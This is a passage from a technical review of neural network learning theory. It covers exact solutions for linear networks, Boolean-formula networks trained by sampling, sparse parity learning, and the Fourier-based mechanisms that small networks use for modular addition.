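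In the noisy task, starting the output layer with much larger weights than the first layer removes the benefit of stopping early. Throughout training, the network's matrix is a scaled-down copy of the sum of the teacher and the noise. At scale $g$, the test error is about $(1-g)^2+5.6g^2$, which never falls below about 0.85. The rich network reached 0.16 on the same data with the same architecture.

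*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solved the full two-layer problem for a broad class of starting weights, without assuming that they are aligned with the task. The starting weights must be $\lambda$-balanced, meaning that $W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}=\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This condition is the matrix version of $c^2-b^2=\lambda$, and gradient flow preserves it. The solution gives the network's function, hidden representation and tangent kernel at every moment, and it matched simulations exactly.

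It also shows what the features become. With $\lambda=0$, the hidden layer comes to represent the input patterns of the task's modes, each in proportion to $\sqrt s$. In the two-output example, it represents the sum of the inputs twice as strongly as their difference. The theory doesn't determine which hidden unit carries which pattern, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the function unchanged. For large $\lambda$, the layer with the larger weights stays almost independent of the task, while the layer with the smaller weights aligns with the task. The tangent kernel hardly changes because the layer with the smaller weights contributes little to it, so a network can be lazy by that measure and still have some task-specific features.

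The shape of the network also matters. In a network with more inputs than outputs, large weights in the output layer produce lazy training. With large weights in the first layer, training is lazy only at first, because the hidden units cover only part of the input space, which usually doesn't contain the whole solution. The first layer's weights then have to change direction, and the kernel changes after a delay that grows with the size of $\lambda$.

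### What the exact solutions need

For the networks and data it covers, this theory does well on most of the six tests. It derives the training path and the features (up to a rotation of the hidden layer) from the architecture, the starting weights, the data and the learning rule. Lampinen and Ganguli's formulas then give the test error if the strengths of the teacher modes and the noise level are known. The same equations predict the effect of changing the depth, the starting weights or the noise. The theory's main restrictions concern the starting weights, the inputs and the linearity of the network.

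An aligned start requires knowing the task's modes before training. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that the usual alternative, exact balance with $\lambda=0$, does not hold for random Gaussian weights either. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), there is no reason to expect balance in standard networks with practical starting weights. Dominé and colleagues partly address this by proving that very wide networks with a common random initialisation approach $\lambda$-balance. But their exact solution requires the hidden layer to have the same number of units as the smaller of the input and output layers, so it doesn't cover very wide hidden layers.

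In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) explain why an aligned start is nevertheless a good approximation when the weights start small. They start the output layer at zero and the first layer at small random weights with a regular structure. The network's patterns first turn towards those of the task, while its loss and the strengths of its modes barely change. The modes grow only after this silent phase, the strongest first. If $\rho$ measures the size of the starting weights, the modes learned by time $t$ are roughly those stronger than $\ln(1/\rho)/(2t)$, which agrees with the formula for an aligned start. Martin and colleagues prove this even when the number of modes grows with the size of the network. They still assume whitened inputs and don't study generalisation.

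Exact solutions are generally unavailable without whitening. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied data that vary much more in one direction than in all the others. In their main example, the variance in that direction is 21 times as large, and the target has a component of 0.3 along it and 0.95 across it. The input-output correlation, which drives early training, has components of 6.3 and 0.95. The network therefore first learns a function that points mostly along the high-variance direction, although the target lies mostly across it, and then turns sharply towards the target. Watanabe and colleagues reduced this path to two equations and derived a formula for the final test error, which is lower when the target lies closer to the high-variance direction.

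Linearity is the most serious restriction. A deep linear network can be useful when a matrix is the right kind of answer, and researchers have used the same mathematics to explain how word vectors form. But a linear network of any depth can't learn the rule $u$ times $v$ any better than the two-weight model can. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to hold in some nonlinear networks early in training, while small weights keep the units close to linear, but to become less accurate later.

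## What does the Boolean-formula case achieve?

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) describe their study as an end-to-end, analytically tractable case that links a network's prior, its training (including the formation of features) and its generalisation. The network is nonlinear, takes bits as inputs, and has weights that can be read as a logical formula. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

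### A network that is a formula

A formula in disjunctive normal form is an OR of ANDs. Each AND is a term, and it joins literals, which are input bits or their negations. The formula ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$ has two terms and three literals. Three-bit parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, needs four terms:

$$(x_1\bar x_2\bar x_3)\lor(\bar x_1x_2\bar x_3)\lor(\bar x_1\bar x_2x_3)\lor(x_1x_2x_3),$$

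where $\bar x$ means NOT $x$. No shorter formula works. A term that leaves out one of the bits is true for two inputs that differ only in that bit, and since flipping a bit always changes the parity, the term is wrong for one of them. Each term can therefore cover only one input, and four of the eight inputs have an odd number of ones. In general, $k$-bit parity needs $2^{k-1}$ terms of $k$ literals each.

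The matching network is a two-layer ReLU network whose weights into the hidden units are each −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit's constant $b_j$ is 1 minus the number of its weights that equal 1. The output layer adds the units and returns 1 if the total is above zero. For the term $x_1$ AND $x_2$, the weights are (1, 1, 0) and the constant is −1, so the unit computes $\max(x_1+x_2-1,0)$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. For $x_3$ alone, the weights are (0, 0, 1) and the constant is 0. A weight of −1 stands for a negated bit. One extra sign lets the network negate the whole formula.

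Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that $2^{n-1}$ hidden units are enough to represent every Boolean function of $n$ bits. If more than half of the outputs are 1, the hidden units can encode the inputs with output 0, and the network can negate the result.

Each setting of the weights corresponds to exactly one formula and vice versa, apart from the order of the hidden units. A function has many formulas, because a formula can repeat terms or use longer ones than necessary. Mingard therefore measures a function's complexity by the number of literals in its shortest formula, $K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)$, which is 3 for ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$ and 12 for three-bit parity. Every literal is a weight of size 1, so the sum of the squared first-layer weights equals the number of literals, and the smallest sum that lets the network compute $f$ is $K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)$.

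### What random weights compute

To get the prior over functions, Mingard draws each first-layer weight from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and tosses a coin for the negation. With three bits, each hidden unit has 27 possible settings. For ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$ without negation, 12 of them are harmless, because a unit may hold one of the formula's terms, a longer version of one, or all zeros. For parity, only the four exact terms and the zero setting are harmless, so a network with four hidden units must hold the four terms in some order. Counting all the combinations for four hidden units, about one random network in 208 computes the short formula and one in 22,000 computes parity.

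Mingard also drew 100 million random networks with four input bits and eight hidden units. Together they computed all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with the length of its formula, and this relation was tighter than the one with Lempel-Ziv complexity. The two measures can disagree a lot. For example, a string that repeats 01001 has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but its formula is long because a pattern of length five doesn't line up with the input bits. The sample never included four-bit parity, whose probability is $8!/3^{32}$, or about $2\times10^{-11}$.

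However, formula length does not determine the prior. Mingard finds that parities are much rarer than functions of similar formula length whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1, and that the prior depends strongly on the number of hidden units. Each extra term can only change outputs from 0 to 1, so a very wide random network almost always computes a constant function.

His training experiments use seven bits and 128 hidden units. At that size, his formulas imply that at least 94% of random networks compute a constant. The AND of all seven bits has seven literals, yet its probability is about 2 in 10,000 because it is nearly constant. The function $x_1$ has one literal, but its probability is below $10^{-61}$, because all 128 units must be compatible with it and only about a third of each unit's settings are. A uniform choice among all functions would give it a higher probability, $3\times10^{-39}$.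 The claim that the prior exponentially favours short formulas is therefore too strong for this network. The network may still learn $x_1$, since learning depends only on the odds among functions that fit the training data.

### Training by sampling

Weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1 have no gradient to follow, so Mingard and colleagues train with a Monte Carlo method called Metropolis-Hastings. At each step, the sampler proposes a change to one randomly chosen weight. If $\Delta L$ is the change in training error and $\Delta N$ the change in the number of non-zero weights, it accepts with probability

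$$\min\!\left\{1,\;e^{-\kappa\,\Delta L-\lambda\,\Delta N}\right\}.$$

They set $\kappa$ to 1,000. With 96 training examples, the sampler then accepts about one in 33,000 proposals that would add one training mistake. If $\lambda$ is zero and the sampler runs long enough, it is equally likely to visit any network that fits the data, so it finds the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability.

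The constant $\lambda$ plays the role of weight decay. If the networks with the fewest non-zero weights dominate the total probability of each function, then

$$P_\lambda(f\mid S)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda K_{\mathrm{DNF}}(f)}\,P(f\mid S),$$

and weight decay is a direct penalty on formula length. This approximation needs a large $\lambda$. A weight that doesn't affect the function can be non-zero in two ways and zero in only one, so the odds are $2e^{-\lambda}$ to 1 that it is non-zero. At the reported value of 0.01, they are 1.98 to 1, hardly different from 2 to 1 without weight decay. Yet the networks in the experiments lost most of their non-zero weights. One possible reason is that the program multiplied $\lambda$ by $\kappa$, which would give a penalty of 10 and make the approximation a good one.

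The training sets contained 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 possible inputs, and the remaining inputs formed the test set. Mingard averaged the results over ten random draws. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than guessing on parities of six or seven bits. With weight decay, they learned the one-bit parity perfectly from 64 examples, and accuracy improved for parities of up to four bits. In one example with a four-bit parity, test accuracy reached 89% without weight decay. With weight decay, it reached 100%, and the first layer contained exactly the eight terms of the shortest formula.

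Mingard compared the sampler with an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the training data. For parities of up to four bits, the sampler with weight decay did almost as well as the search. This is the study's most useful result, because the shortest formula can be found without any training and predicts both the features and the answers on unseen inputs.

### Why more examples can make parity worse

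For the most complex parity, which depends on all the input bits, test accuracy fell as the training set grew. Mingard explains this with four bits. If the inputs run in order from 0000 to 1111, the correct outputs are 0110 1001 1001 0110. If the network is trained on the first four inputs, the shortest formula that fits them ignores the first two bits and predicts 0110 for every group of four, which is right for 4 of the 12 unseen inputs. If it is trained on the first eight, the shortest formula ignores only the first bit, predicts 0110 1001 again for the other eight, and gets them all wrong.

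Something similar happens when the training examples are random. Under full parity, flipping one bit of an input always flips the output, so an input's neighbours, which differ from it in one bit, all have the opposite output. If an unseen input should give 0, its neighbours give 1, and the shortest formula tends to cover them with shorter terms that also cover the unseen input. If it should give 1, its neighbours give 0, which prevents a short term for another input from covering it too. With 96 of the 128 inputs in the training set, an average of more than five of an unseen input's seven neighbours are training examples, so the formula is usually wrong. A preference for short formulas therefore predicts failure on full parity as well as success on the simpler parities.

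### How much of the chain is derived

The study states its starting point completely. Its features are easy to interpret by construction, because each hidden unit's constant depends on its weights, which makes the unit correspond to a term. In an ordinary ReLU network the constants don't depend on the weights, and a unit may compute something that matches no term. The theory must still predict which terms appear, and it does this only when weight decay is strong enough to select the shortest formula.

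The explanation is weakest on the training path. Mingard and colleagues describe the dynamics as predictable, but the theory gives only the sampler's long-run distribution, not the steps or time needed to reach it. They attribute the failure on six and seven bits partly to the limited number of steps, but the theory doesn't calculate how many are needed. The test accuracies come from running the sampler.

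Mingard also tried an algorithm he calls SGD-like. At each step it tests every possible change to a single weight, about 1,900 in all, and shortlists those that reduce the error most on a batch of examples. With a fixed probability it picks the shortlisted change that leaves the fewest non-zero weights, and otherwise it picks one at random. The results resembled the sampler's, and Mingard concludes that stochastic gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner in this setting. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm never calculates a gradient. Like the sampler, it changes one weight at a time and judges the change by its effect on the error.

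He also trained continuous two-layer ReLU networks of the same width by stochastic gradient descent, using half of the training set in each batch. Their test accuracies were broadly similar to those of the discrete networks, except that they learned parities of many bits more easily. Mingard attributes this to a slightly weaker bias towards simple functions. The experiment suggests that the pattern of easy and hard targets doesn't depend on discrete weights. However, the correspondence with Boolean formulas and the expressions for the prior don't apply to continuous networks, so the explanation doesn't carry over to them.

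Mingard acknowledges that the study is limited to discrete networks and Boolean inputs, that the sampler becomes impractical when inputs have many bits, and that his algorithms don't capture all properties of continuous optimisation. Size is also a serious obstacle, since a network that can express every function of 50 bits needs about $5.6\times10^{14}$ hidden units.

Two other methods use the link between networks and logic to build networks that people can read, but neither explains what gradient descent does. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks whose nodes take only the values −1 and 1. Their method looks for weights that satisfy a set of constraints instead of minimising a loss, and under certain conditions the result is provably equivalent to a network of simple logic gates. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean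 Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes a method that learns a formula first and then copies it exactly into a ReLU network. In experiments, this method has a clear advantage when the target depends on a few inputs at a time, as it assumes, but it can miss joint structure when that assumption fails.

### Read-once formulas under gradient descent

A read-once formula uses each variable at most once, as in ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_3$ AND $x_4$). In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) used gradient methods to train convex networks (ones whose output is a convex function of their input) on such formulas, with uniformly random bits as inputs. The networks converged to compact solutions in which the hidden units lined up with the terms of the formula.

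The training data do not force this outcome, since a lookup table with one hidden unit for each training example whose output is 1 would fit them just as well. Bronstein and colleagues point out that many networks with zero training error lack units aligned with the terms. Their network has continuous weights and is trained with gradients, so their setup is closer to ordinary practice than Mingard's sampler. However, the alignment is an experimental observation, and a read-once formula is a particularly easy target.

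Gradient descent doesn't always give each term its own unit. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, trained on an AND of eight clauses, each an OR of two variables. The network uses what the paper calls feature channel coding, in which the variables of a clause share a pattern of weights across several hidden units. The units take part in more than one clause, so one can't read the formula off a single row of weights.

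### Sparse parity and hidden progress

In a sparse parity task, the correct answer is the product of $k$ relevant inputs out of $n$, each −1 or 1. With 50 inputs and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible triples, and about 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one. Finding it is still hard, because a guess with two of the three inputs right predicts no more accurately than a completely wrong guess.

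*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) shows how much this depends on the data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a two-layer ReLU network on a parity of five out of 128 inputs. Training failed when each input was equally likely to be −1 or 1, but the network learned the task perfectly when each input was 1 with probability 0.6. The imbalance gives each relevant input an average correlation of $0.2^4=0.0016$ with the answer, compared with $0.2^6=0.000064$ for an irrelevant one. They also prove that a form of gradient descent that trains one layer at a time learns tree-shaped logic circuits when every gate that matters is sufficiently correlated with the answer. The network in this proof has the same wiring as the circuit, so part of the solution is built into the architecture.

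In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case with balanced inputs. They used $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and 15 main network designs ranging from two-layer ReLU networks to a single unit with a sine function. With at least one learning rate, every combination of settings succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 trials. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which fits with the failure when five of 128 inputs were relevant. In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly.

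The network does not seem to find the answer by random search. If it did, some runs would succeed early by luck, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on the random choice of examples.

Barak and colleagues instead attribute the success to a small, steady signal in the gradient. For a ReLU unit with 51 inputs and equal starting weights, trained on the parity of four of those inputs, the update to the weight on input $i$ depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ over the examples that activate the unit, where $y$ is the correct answer. If $x_i$ is relevant, it appears twice in the product and cancels, since $x_i^2=1$, leaving a product of three inputs. If $x_i$ is irrelevant, the result is a product of five. Averaged over all inputs, with inactive examples counted as zero, the signal is about 0.0011 in size for a relevant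 weight and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. Random variation in a batch of a few hundred examples is much larger than either number, but the signal points the same way at every step, so it adds up.

The long plateau has a simple cause in a network that Barak and colleagues designed for analysis, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of separate blocks of inputs, each with one relevant input. Suppose there are four blocks of 100 inputs, all weights start at the same small value $a_0$, and training maximises the average product of the output and the correct answer. Under gradient flow only the relevant weights change, and each follows

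$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^3,\qquad a(t)=\frac{a_0}{\sqrt{1-2a_0^2t}}.$$

The weights grow without limit as $t$ approaches $T=1/(2a_0^2)$. After 96% of that time they have grown fivefold, but the other 99 weights in each block still have a larger combined effect on the output, and the network gets about 49% of its answers wrong. Almost all the visible improvement happens in the remaining 4% of the time. Barak and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error under gradient flow stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the time before convergence. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent with large enough batches learns sparse parities on ordinary two-layer networks.

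These results bear on Mingard's use of a Metropolis sampler. Barak and colleagues reject the explanation that gradient descent finds a sparse parity through a search resembling Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. A Metropolis sampler is closely related to Langevin dynamics. It may end at similar functions to gradient descent, but its path is a poor guide to how gradient descent finds a sparse parity.

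Barak and colleagues explain less about generalisation. Their main experiments and theorems use fresh examples at every step, so a network can't succeed by memorising a fixed training set. In separate experiments with small fixed training sets, some networks fitted the training data early and generalised only much later, a delay known as grokking.

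## How does a trained network compute modular addition?

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Researchers often use this task to study grokking, and they understand the networks that learn it in more detail than almost any others.

The network receives each number as a label, with one input for each of the $p$ possibilities, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is closer to 6 than to 17. A lookup table could store the answer for every pair of numbers, but trained networks usually learn a more compact method.

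### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm used by a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer represents each input symbol by a learned list of numbers called an embedding. Attention then mixes the embeddings of different symbols in proportions that depend on the symbols, and a layer of hidden units processes the result. This transformer had 512 ReLU units and learned addition modulo $p=113$ from 30% of the possible pairs.

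The embeddings placed the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/p$, so the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle $k$ times. Adding $b$ then amounts to rotating by the angle $\omega b$. The network gets the position of the sum from the standard identities

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
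$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. It needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

One circle is not precise enough, because with $p=113$ and a single frequency, the best wrong answers score 99.8% as high as the right one. The network instead added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a number close to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on others.

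Nanda and colleagues tested this description by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the hidden layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Their formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

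These tests establish what enters and leaves the hidden layer, but not how ReLU units, which add and clip but don't multiply, produce the products in the identities.

### One wave per hidden unit

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined a simpler network in which every step is visible. It has two layers, 512 ReLU units, no attention and no constants $b_j$, and it adds numbers modulo $p=23$. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight $\theta[j]$ and one outgoing weight $\xi[j]$ for every number $j$. The unit adds $\theta[a]$ and $\theta[b]$, applies the ReLU, and multiplies by $\xi[c]$ to get its contribution to the score of $c$.

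After training, both sets of weights were cosine waves over the numbers 0 to 22:

$$\theta[j]=\alpha\cos(\omega j+\phi),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos(\omega j+\psi).$$

A weight pattern of this shape is a Fourier feature. Its phase, $\phi$ or $\psi$, says how far the wave is shifted. He and colleagues found four regularities:

- Each unit uses a single frequency, the same for its incoming and outgoing weights.
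- The outgoing phase is twice the incoming one, so $\psi=2\phi$.
- The units cover all 11 possible frequencies, and within each frequency their phases are spread evenly around the circle.
- The sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly the same for all units.

They trained this network on all 529 pairs, so the experiment shows how the network adds but not whether it generalises. They studied generalisation in separate runs on part of the data.

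### How the scores add up

The calculation is easiest if the units square their input instead of applying the ReLU. The sum of two cosines is a product, so a unit receives

$$\theta[a]+\theta[b]=2\alpha\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big).$$

Squaring this and multiplying by $\xi[c]$ gives the unit's contribution to the score of $c$:

$$\alpha^2\beta\cos^2\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\phi)+\cos\big(\omega(a+b+c)+4\phi\big)\Big].$$

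The first term in the brackets is useful. The other two depend on the unit's phase and are noise. If the phases are spread evenly, the noise terms cancel across units and the useful terms add up.

Three units with frequency 1 and phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to show this for 5 + 9. A single unit can't identify the answer, because the inputs change the size of its outgoing wave but not where it peaks.

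| Phase of the unit | Where its outgoing wave peaks | Size of the wave for 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.11 |
| 60° | 15⅓ | 0.97 |
| 120° | 7⅔ | 0.42 |

None of the three waves peaks at 14, but their sum does. The sum is also a broad wave, and the neighbouring answers 13 and 15 score 96% as much as 14.

Adding all 11 frequencies sharpens the peak. For any whole number $d$, the sum of $\cos(2\pi kd/23)$ over the 11 frequencies is 11 if $d$ is a multiple of 23 and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. If the factor $\cos^2(\omega(a-b)/2)$ were absent, only the correct answer would stand out. With the factor included, each frequency contributes

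$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(14-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(10-c)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(18-c),$$

which has smaller peaks at 10 and 18, the doubles of 5 and 9. Summed over all frequencies, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for 14, 4.75 for 10 and for 18, and −1 for the other 20 answers. For a sum such as 7 + 7, the false peaks coincide with the true one, and 14 scores 22.

The network converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the score. The scores for 5 + 9 give 14 a probability of 99.3%, which rises to 99.998% if the weights grow until the scores double. Training therefore doesn't need to remove the false peaks, because larger weights make their probabilities negligible.

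He and colleagues call this process majority voting and prove the general formula for any odd prime $p$. The proof assumes that every frequency has the same number of units, that the phases cancel exactly and that the sizes are equal. The trained network meets these conditions only approximately, and its 512 units cannot be split equally among 11 frequencies.

### Changing the activation function after training

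He and colleagues trained the network with ReLU units, so using a formula for squaring units needs some justification. To provide it, they replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without further training.

| Replacement for the ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$, $x^2$, $x^4$ or $x^8$ | 100% |
| $e^x$ or $\ln(1+e^{2x})$ | 100% |
| $x$ | 4.1% |
| $x^3$ | 3.6% |

Guessing gives 4.3% accuracy. The phases explain the pattern. A unit that squares its input produces a wave with phase $2\phi$, which matches the outgoing phase, so the phases cancel and every unit contributes the same term. A unit that passes its input on unchanged, or cubes it, produces only waves whose phases are odd multiples of $\phi$. These never match $2\phi$, so each unit's term still depends on its phase, and the terms add up to nearly zero. The ReLU equals $\tfrac12(x+\lvert x\rvert)$. Its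 $x$ terms cancel across units in the same way, so the network's answer comes from the $\lvert x\rvert$ terms.

This is good evidence for the explanation, because we would have no reason to expect a table of memorised answers to keep working after such a change, or to fail for exactly these functions. The function may still matter during training, since the network might not learn the same weights if it started with $x^8$.

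### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

The two-layer network doesn't use quite the same algorithm as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can learn different methods from the same data. For addition modulo $p=59$, it compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always mixes the inputs in fixed proportions.

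The ordinary transformer used the rotation method, which they named the Clock. The other used a method they named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The resulting score is

$$\Big|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c),$$

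which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. He and colleagues' network also averages its inputs in effect, and the squared version of this factor causes its false peaks.

The factor gives the Pizza a weakness that the Clock doesn't have. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints lie at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so a network that uses only midpoints can't distinguish the two pairs. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by reducing the embeddings to one circle at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs and was 32.8% overall. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With several circles the network can compensate,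 since inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the width of the network and how much the attention could adapt to the input. Networks with more adaptable attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more adaptability before they switched from the Pizza to the Clock. They suggest that the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

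Many trained networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples, only 34% had circular embeddings by a strict criterion. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these methods are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. To add two numbers with $p=35$, one can find the sum's remainders after division by 5 and by 7. If these are 4 and 0, the answer must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and 14 is the only number below 35 in both groups.

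When $p$ is prime, no such exact groups exist, but a circle provides approximate ones. With $p=23$ and frequency 5, the numbers 18, 9, 0, 14 and 5 are consecutive on the circle. A ReLU unit at that frequency is active only for a stretch of neighbours like these. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency narrows the answer to one stretch and that the output layer finds the number that all the stretches share.

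They also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming that units compute single waves and that the frequencies are random. With six frequencies and $p=113$, there is at least a 90% probability that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a thousand times larger, 11 frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks with embeddings also grew roughly as the logarithm of $p$. To test the description of individual units, they replaced the units in networks of one to four hidden layers with fitted waves, and the networks without attention kept 100% accuracy. Deeper transformers needed a more complicated combination of waves after the first layer.

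The result makes the variety of solutions look less arbitrary, but it leaves out detail. The Clock and the Pizza both fit the abstract description, yet they fail on different inputs when reduced to one circle, so predicting these failures still requires knowing the specific algorithm.

The circular solution can also appear in networks that learn more than modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a network trained on a compositional arithmetic task and reports that the inputs to one of the network's units almost perfectly match a wave pattern that Andrey Gromov derived for modular addition.

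### How much of the network does the explanation capture?

A researcher who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave much more attention to larger numbers and copied whichever number got the most attention. The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, using different amounts of this explanation.

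| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of the work, but they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. A small unexplained remainder in one part of the network may do no harm in practice, but a proof can't rely on that, so the worst cases from several parts multiply. Gross and colleagues see this as a main obstacle to short proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores an explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

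Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the same standard to the hidden layer of Pizza networks with $p=59$. Earlier researchers had confirmed what this layer computes by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big),0\Big)\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

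Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle under the curve, at a position given by its phase. The total area of the rectangles approaches the Pizza's score as the number of units grows, which is how ReLU units can produce the right wave without multiplication. This is the ReLU version of the cancellation in He and colleagues' formula.

This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error on all inputs with computation that grows with the number of units, rather than with the number of units times the number of input pairs. The proved bound on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100% is informative, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Part of the gap comes from the explanation and part from the proof. For example, they knew that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but had no efficient way to use this. A loose bound alone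 is therefore not enough to tell whether a researcher has misunderstood the network or lacks the mathematics to use what they know.

They also repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the actual errors were all below 10%, and the typical proved limit was 40%.

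The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in the main network's scores, but the Clock formula explained 98%, even though the network has no adaptable attention. Yip and colleagues traced the better fit to a weaker second wave in most units, at twice the main frequency, which the Pizza description had missed. This wave adds to the correct score when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the main circle, where the Pizza is weakest. An explanation can therefore be right about the main mechanism but omit a part that matters for the hardest inputs.

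### Why this algorithm and not another

Decoding the weights doesn't explain why training produced waves. The main network that He and colleagues studied saw every pair during training, so a lookup table of all 529 answers would have fitted its data just as well. The Clock, the Pizza and the non-circular solutions all reach perfect accuracy on this task too.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no embeddings learns about $p/2$ of them, as He and colleagues' network did. McCracken and colleagues found that adding trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful. Their theorem explains why a handful is enough, but they write that they don't know why these additions reduce the number.

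The task can't determine which particular frequencies a network uses. If $p$ is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor and taking remainders modulo $p$ keeps all the sums correct. This relabelling can turn any frequency into any other, so the task gives no reason to prefer frequency 14 to frequency 15. In Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, the main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. The seeds changed the starting weights and the selection of training pairs, so the choice must depend on those. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the emergence of Fourier features still had no precise theoretical explanation.

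## Why does the network get right the sums it never saw?

Modular addition is easiest to analyse when the training set contains every pair. He et al. used this version to derive where the waves come from. In their equations, each hidden unit starts with several frequencies that all grow at once, and the one whose incoming and outgoing phases start closest to alignment outgrows the others. But a network trained on every pair has no unseen sums, so this derivation can't explain why a network generalises.

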